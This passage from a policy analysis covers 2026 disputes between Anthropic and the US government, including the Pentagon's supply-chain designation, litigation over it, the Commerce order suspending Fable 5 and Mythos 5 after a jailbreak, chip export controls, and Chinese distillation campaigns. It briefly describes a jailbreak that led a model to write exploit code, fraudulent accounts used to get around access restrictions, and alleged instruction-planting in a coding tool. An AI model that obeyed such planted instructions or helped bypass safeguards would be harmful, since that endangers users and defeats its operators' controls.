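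The text gives the majority some support, since "any person" is much broader than "an adversary" and someone can extract data without wishing the owner harm. But the majority's reading is broad enough that every frontier AI company manipulates its products in Katsas's sense, because they all train their models to decline some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical commentary, asks whether a logistics contractor would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. Under FASCSA, the secretary can exclude such a supplier only after also finding that removal is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. How much this protects suppliers depends on how closely judges examine those findings. Henderson's reading seems safer because it distinguishes suppliers who hide what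 they are doing from those who argue about it in advance.

### The case that Anthropic endangered operations

Alongside its insults, the Pentagon had a serious argument. A commander who relies on a model needs to know it will work in combat, and nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do. A new version might behave differently in a way that testing misses. If the supplier also has strong views about which missions are acceptable, the customer has to worry that those views might affect the next version.

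Michael's memo also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Two Anthropic executives replied in declarations that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version replaces the old one completely, and only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The government produced no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off, but a week later his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon decides when to install any new version, so it had time to consult Anthropic first.

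At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Katsas suggested that even setting aside the rhetoric and the "kill switch", the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Axios noted that other companies' models are unpredictable too. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasized trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines". In September, the majority accepted a version of this argument, holding that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

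The evidence for that fear looks different in the two cases. According to Steptoe, the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would breach its terms. Lin's order describes what appear to be the same events less dramatically. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the public version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the military incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive, while talking to a software supplier, had questioned a use of Claude. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the February orders that the company had no objection.

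These incidents are a poor basis for predicting sabotage but a somewhat better one for predicting friction, which was closer to what the majority was looking for. A meeting on 4 December also gives some reason to predict friction. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said there that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but to a military planner, having to call a supplier during an attack would look very much like a veto. However, the limits had existed for two years, and during that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

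Whether the Pentagon had good reason to distrust Claude is also a separate question from what it could legally do about it. Lawfare's early analysis accepted that Claude raised some worrying questions about reliability but concluded that the designation exceeded the law. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

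The Pentagon's best reply was that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out when Anthropic was a subcontractor. The concern was real, because much of the military's access came through other firms such as Palantir. Lin found this unpersuasive because Michael's memo never mentioned the concern and existing rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred.

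### How far the judges deferred

Both courts accepted that the executive branch knows more about national security than judges do. They differed over how much it had to show before they would defer to it.

Lin examined whether the Pentagon had followed the required procedure. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees asserted that no such measure was available but didn't discuss any alternatives. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the outcome, and Lin inferred that officials had produced the record to justify a decision already made.

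According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit majority asked only whether the determination was reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court had hinted at this approach in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion. When it did so, it compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

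The courts also disagreed on how the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's post, affected due process. The majority excused the lack of a prior hearing because of the urgency, and thought Anthropic had a fair chance to respond afterwards. Lin found no urgency, because the Pentagon planned to use Claude for up to six more months and was still negotiating with Anthropic. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own ruling, nine days earlier, that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice before labelling it a Chinese military company.

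She also thought that the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fears. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos. These facts are strong evidence against a real fear of sabotage, because a government would not force a company it suspected of sabotage to supply its military. They are weaker evidence against the milder worry about reliability, because a military can badly need a product from a supplier it distrusts, and the distrust matters most when the need is great.

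Former senior national security officials, former secretaries of the armed services and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. So did 149 former judges and a group of OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only one outside brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. The briefs are arguments and prove nothing about what Claude might do, but the former officials' support makes it hard to claim that anyone with security experience would share the Pentagon's view.

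### Punishment for speech or for refusing a clause

The two courts contradict each other most directly on why the government acted. Both accepted that Anthropic had engaged in speech that the First Amendment protects and that the government had then harmed the company.

Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". In his memo, Michael also held the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. The government imposed the measures one day after Amodei's public statement, while the private emails remained polite. To win on this point, the government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly, and Lin concluded that it had not shown this.

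The D.C. Circuit majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public views and its exclusion, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The sequence of events gives this some support. Amodei had written about the dangers of AI for years without losing a contract, and Hegseth issued his ultimatum on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept a clause, not that it stop speaking publicly. However, newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks by then.

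The Pentagon probably broke with Anthropic because of the refusal, and much of what it did next was a response to the publicity. A customer that cannot agree terms ordinarily buys elsewhere. Extending the ban to housing regulators and to the private dealings of every defence contractor did not protect military networks, but it warned other suppliers. The courts were also judging partly different actions. Lin was reviewing Trump's order and the ban on contractors' dealings, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower FASCSA exclusion. The contradiction remains, because the same secretary signed both determinations on the same day.

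Lin also worried about where the government's argument might lead. She asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

### Where contractors stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Such requests rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with Lin's ruling and the novelty of the questions. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That argument understates the case's importance, because the power at issue would apply to every AI supplier to the military.

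The September ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in defence work. Contractors whose agreements contain the standard FASCSA clauses may have to identify and report any use of Anthropic's products in their government work, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. It is less clear what happens when a contractor uses Claude for payroll or other general business, and lawyers expect to address that case by case.

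The Pentagon has added to the confusion. By 19 October it had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe. It had also suggested that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even for work unrelated to a government contract, which may exceed its powers under the Act. Cautious contractors might well drop Claude altogether, which would extend the exclusion's effect beyond its legal scope.

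### What the case says about company power

Anthropic publicly refused its own government's demand and kept its two limits, which supports the view that AI companies are powers in their own right. But it could not make the Pentagon accept those limits. The bargaining account predicts this kind of stalemate when both sides have alternatives.

The government then used powers that no ordinary customer has. Anthropic went to court, as any citizen or business might, and depended on a judge to lift the worst of the punishment. A company that needs a court to protect it from its government has rights but not sovereign power. The court in Washington also showed how much a state can lawfully do to a supplier, at least while the ruling stands.

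It is harder to judge how much the punishment hurt Anthropic. Its record share sale in November went ahead with the FASCSA exclusion in force, so the exclusion clearly did not cripple the company. But Lin had blocked the broader measures after less than a month, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared if every US military supplier had been forced to choose between the Pentagon and Claude.

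A single case also doesn't show how other companies would behave. Anthropic had fast-growing commercial revenue, and it told the court that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. A developer that depended on government work might have signed. Lawsuits give a skewed picture of relations between companies and states because they happen only when bargaining fails and one side can afford to sue. The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms left no comparable record of emails and declarations, so outsiders can't tell whether they agreed with those terms or decided that resisting would do them too much harm.

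## Government control over who may use a frontier model

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it had little legal authority over Anthropic's other customers. The Commerce Department has much more, because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive technologies American companies may export, to whom and on what conditions. A company that ignores those decisions risks criminal penalties. BIS has applied these powers to AI chips since 2022. It first applied them to finished models in June 2026, and Anthropic switched off its two most capable products for all customers worldwide.

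### Controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chip exports through licences. It specifies which chips need a licence, mainly by their computing power, and for which destinations and buyers, then judges each application under a published policy. The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, aimed to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, the licence requirement has also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied wherever the subsidiary operates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

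In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which revised the export controls on chips and added one on the weights of certain advanced closed models (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May that it was scrapping the rule. In September BIS extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, but it then suspended that change for a year from 10 November (BIS, 2025).

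The clearest loosening came in January 2026. Until then, companies seeking to sell advanced chips to China faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that they should expect a refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for certain chips. It limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that American customers receive. Sellers must also show that Chinese orders will not use up factory capacity that American orders need, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users.

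That last condition points to a large gap in the controls. They governed where a chip went, but a Chinese developer could use the same chip over the internet by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close the gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

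The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce considers diversion likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report what they ship. BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which lets an agency act first and take comments later (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It took effect three days after BIS announced it.

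Both supporters and critics of chip controls can cite the rental market as evidence. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia). Chinese companies would have less reason to rent so much capacity abroad if they could get enough good chips at home, so the estimate suggests that the controls do restrict supply, but also that they have had serious gaps.

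Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. This is one person's research, not a published study. Even if he is right, the developers may have rented the chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until that month, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, though it would also have benefited Nvidia.

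Nobody can observe how capable Chinese models would have been without the controls. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that the controls make computing power more expensive and harder to get in China. How much the November rule adds will depend on whether data centre operators can find out who really owns their customers, and whether those customers can stay under the limit by spreading their work across unconnected sites.

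### What the June executive order asks of developers

Chips give Washington a say in who can build a frontier model. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, concerns models that American companies have already built. The order's text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not require companies to give the government their newest models before public deployment, although Fried, in the Hudson Institute report *Who Governs the Machine?*, writes that it does.

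Section 3 of the order directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It also directs them to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who may get it well before the public does. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, as its text states.

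An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the industry feared a window that long could delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results.

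The order is voluntary, but it protects developers less than it seems to. Its ban on mandatory licensing limits only how officials can interpret Section 3, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used its existing export powers ten days later.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted defenders in Project Glasswing. Like their November successors, they were one model with different safeguards. US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. A person close to Anthropic told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release.

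Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder and supplier, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report before acting, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026),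 an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain what those users could do with them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly gave a fuller account, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious jailbreak, which he described as making a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused the officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model.

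Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which essentially amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. It argued that recalling every model with a similar weakness would halt nearly all new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

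These are the company's own tests, but others could easily repeat them, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If a Chinese model could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 protected very little. The government's better argument is that the gap the researchers had shown might have led to others, since Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's capabilities behind its safeguards. Officials who feared that had a reason to want the model offline for a few days while someone checked. It is less clear why they needed to threaten prosecution, or why they singled out foreigners when an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

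Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon made the motive for the order look worse. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had judged all models by the same standard and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who in the administration could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

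### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified activity. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. BIS had used these letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a short list of countries and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation is a poor basis for a ban on every foreigner, because the ban also covers people with no link to military intelligence, such as ordinary users in Canada.

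Using Fable 5 is difficult to classify as an "export" because the customer sends text to Anthropic's computers and receives text back, while the weights never leave. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, American law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the person has to receive the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

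Commerce could plausibly reply that distillation makes access a slow release of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with the older case of finished programs, which the rules exclude from deemed exports even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. Commerce could also make a point Rozenshtein raises, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyber weapon. That seems right for some answers, but it does not easily justify banning access to all of them, including recipes and help with spreadsheets, unless the company's filters fail to separate the dangerous ones.

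Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike that for the supply chain risk designation. The Harvard Law Review essay questions it more strongly, and has the stronger argument about ordinary users. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which Congress would hardly need to do if the law already covered such use. That reasoning doesn't extend to Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them work directly with the weights. Anthropic obeyed the order, and a company called Legion Legaltech challenged it in court on 23 June.

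### The terms on which access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

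Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company offered designated officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Much of this built on work Anthropic had already been doing for nearly two years, so Commerce gained less from the order than the number of offers suggests.

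But Lutnick also gave up little. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms remain secret. The letter contains no criteria for a second suspension and no right to a hearing or appeal. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the order came without those safeguards.

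The episode is strong evidence against the idea that a frontier AI company is sovereign. Anthropic had refused a contract clause for months, yet it complied with an export order within hours, even though it thought the order was mistaken and the law behind it was uncertain. The bargaining account predicted this. Keeping the model offline was harder for the government than getting it taken down, because a long ban on a leading American product would have damaged confidence in the whole industry. Rozenshtein observed at the time that both sides wanted a quick settlement.

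The case gives weaker support to the view that states can use AI companies against foreign rivals. A chokepoint is most useful when a state can cut off its adversaries while its friends keep the service. Lutnick tried to cut off only foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, so American hospitals and banks lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. If companies verified their customers more thoroughly, the next order would be more precise, and a government could use it with less harm at home.

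The commercial damage is hard to measure. Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers. Still, the company could not promise them that the same thing wouldn't happen again, and the law firm Spencer Fane now advises businesses to cover sudden government-ordered shutdowns in their AI contracts.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Days after the order against Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. According to Fried, OpenAI at first limited the model to approved partners while federal agencies evaluated its security. Spencer Fane likewise says that, after a government request, OpenAI released the model only to approved customers. Neither says what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

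The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that officials cared about cyber risks only when Anthropic was involved, and it shows how a voluntary system can work after a demonstration of force. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best products on a Friday evening, and a delay of some weeks must have seemed minor by comparison. Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". That may be too strong for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful with the model and to stay on good terms with Washington. Still, the government gained some control over who received the model and when, without a new law.

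### What allies can do about it

Lutnick's order made no exception for allies. Britain had helped to test Fable 5, but its citizens lost access just as Russia's did. The sudden removal weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Allies also waited longer for the stronger model, Mythos 5, which was available only to a set of American organisations when Fable 5 came back. Anthropic was then still discussing its international partners with the government.

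France's Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs, an official advisory body, called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". European officials had warned for years that Washington could turn off technology they relied on. Fried thinks the Trump administration underestimated how strongly its allies would react. Many had treated access to American models as an ordinary commercial matter and now had to plan for losing it overnight, as they might plan for losing a gas supplier.

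Reducing that dependence is slow and expensive. According to Chatham House, many governments already use their purchasing to favour domestic suppliers, and the European Union increasingly sees control of infrastructure, more than regulation, as the source of influence. But Chatham House also warns of a "sovereignty premium", as buyers may have to accept less advanced tools, and moving from well-tested systems to newer ones can introduce security weaknesses. For a ministry worried about hackers, a domestic model that misses software flaws could be more dangerous than an American model it might lose access to. American companies can't easily reassure these governments, because a promise from Anthropic or Google does not bind the Commerce Department.

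Allied governments have also continued to tie themselves to American suppliers. The special access that OpenAI gave several of them in June protects them if another company fails or withdraws, but an export order could restrict OpenAI as easily as it restricted Anthropic. Data centres in allied countries offer similarly limited protection, because their owners need American chips. The November rule put Singapore and Malaysia, which have built large computing industries, on the list of countries that need licences for these chips. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

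Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against a sudden shutdown by Washington, but many of the strongest are Chinese. Fried reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comes close to leading American models on several tests of coding and agent work. An American ally that adopted such a model would have to decide how far to trust it. The ally might also face American objections, since US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models.

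## How China's government and its AI developers work together

An American ally that adopts a Chinese model has to judge how much power Beijing has over the company that made it. American politicians often treat the company and the government as a single actor. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". Both committees' chairmen are Republicans who want to restrict Chinese models, but they could also draw on classified briefings and a seven-month investigation. The public evidence suggests a looser relationship. Private founders and shareholders run most of the companies, while the state supplies some of their money, decides which products they may launch at home and can punish them severely.

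### Owners and investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company through his hedge fund until June 2026, when DeepSeek first took outside money. It raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the other commercial investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and can't sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Only the state-backed AI investment fund could invest directly and vote.

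The state fund contributed roughly 1 billion yuan to DeepSeek's round, about 2 per cent of the total, and Liang kept around 84 per cent of the control, according to the newsletter CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. The fund cannot outvote him, so its stake probably gives officials information and access rather than command. That may be changing, because DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October, partly from some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

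Alibaba is a large investor in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and raised money from several city government funds before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The House committees say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers sustain heavy losses. This support makes a company less willing to offend officials, but it doesn't show that officials choose the company's research or customers.

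### Permission to launch, travel and sell

Chinese officials have more direct power over AI companies' products than over their shares. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules also require output to reflect "core socialist values". The United States has no equivalent, since Trump's June order requests early access to models but does not require it. The Chinese rules mainly cover services offered to the public and political content, and they exempt research and products that the public in China cannot use.

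The government also restricts travel and business deals, though less openly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff could not travel abroad freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. That July several Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. Observers quoted in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) saw the refusals as a sign of a new official approach, but the companies also had their own reasons to decline, because Washington was then accusing Moonshot of misusing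 Anthropic's models.

The companies' interests do diverge from the Communist Party's. The party wants AI to run on Chinese chips, but Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to consultant Paul Triolo in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it did, developers would lose the overseas customers they have been cutting prices to win. These disagreements rarely become public, so outsiders usually have to infer them from what a company buys and sells.

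### What the Chinese military buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its purchases on a public website, and researchers have studied these notices. But they leave out secret programmes, and a request for a system does not prove that anyone built one.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024, and looks closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two. State-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the military still led, particularly among the fifteen most successful bidders, but newer private suppliers as a group won 764 contracts, more than either of those two groups. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA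 requests for proposals from the same two years, which are evidence of what the military wants rather than what it has.

Both datasets end just before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) covers the following months and reports "dozens" of procurement documents over half a year that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. It gives no exact count, and the website posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Neither company replied to Reuters's questions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that CSET researchers reviewed three years of notices and also saw requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition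 company iFlytek. Three groups have found this demand independently, but nobody has measured its size.

It is much less clear that DeepSeek itself helped. Cheung and Lau report that private contractors won most of the contracts involving DeepSeek, including 100 Trust, a company from the coal region of Shanxi that sells hardware built around Huawei chips. A contractor can download DeepSeek's weights and adapt them without asking DeepSeek. The Pentagon could not do that with Claude, so it had to bargain with Anthropic over every limit. A tender naming DeepSeek is therefore very weak evidence that the company wants military customers.

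PLA researchers also disagree about how useful the models are. Some claim that DeepSeek's design lets it train with about 40 per cent less energy than models like GPT-4, and they like that it can run on weaker domestic chips. Others found that the R1 model is too big for small drones and that a more compact one sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also complained that tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Police forces have tried DeepSeek in video surveillance but mostly use it to draft documents, much as the Pentagon's staff use GenAI.mil.

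The PLA has also used American models. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged it very likely that the Chinese military and defence industry had built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. In July 2026 Reuters published a review, carried by NDTV as *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distilling American models for defence purposes. Sunny Cheung, of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases in its own search of the literature.

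In one case, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. In another, researchers at a university close to the arms industry used a small Claude model to produce training data for monitoring social media. Cheung and Reuters were looking for such cases, so their sample proves that they occur but can't show how common they are. It also doesn't show that any of the resulting systems reached soldiers.

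### The distillation accusations

The larger dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models for commercial use. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Just Security reported that Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the allegations against each.

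| Company | Alleged distillation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Use of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extraction of models' written reasoning, and attempts to plant instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
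| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

Anthropic's count of accounts and exchanges presumably comes from its own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. The company can see traffic to its own service better than anyone, but it has to infer who was behind a false account, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The agencies' support makes the accusations considerably more credible, though it is not clear how far the agencies checked the companies' evidence independently. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also said Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them.

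China's government denies wrongdoing. Its embassy in Washington said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, and Chinese officials have accused the United States of AI "hegemonism" and American companies of similar practices. The last complaint has some merit, because distillation is a common technique that the American agencies call legitimate. The agencies object to the false accounts, the disguised traffic and the breach of the suppliers' terms.

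Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes, not distillation. Even if that is true, it wouldn't rule out the separate charge that people linked to the company collected millions of Claude's answers. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they accepted that its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web.

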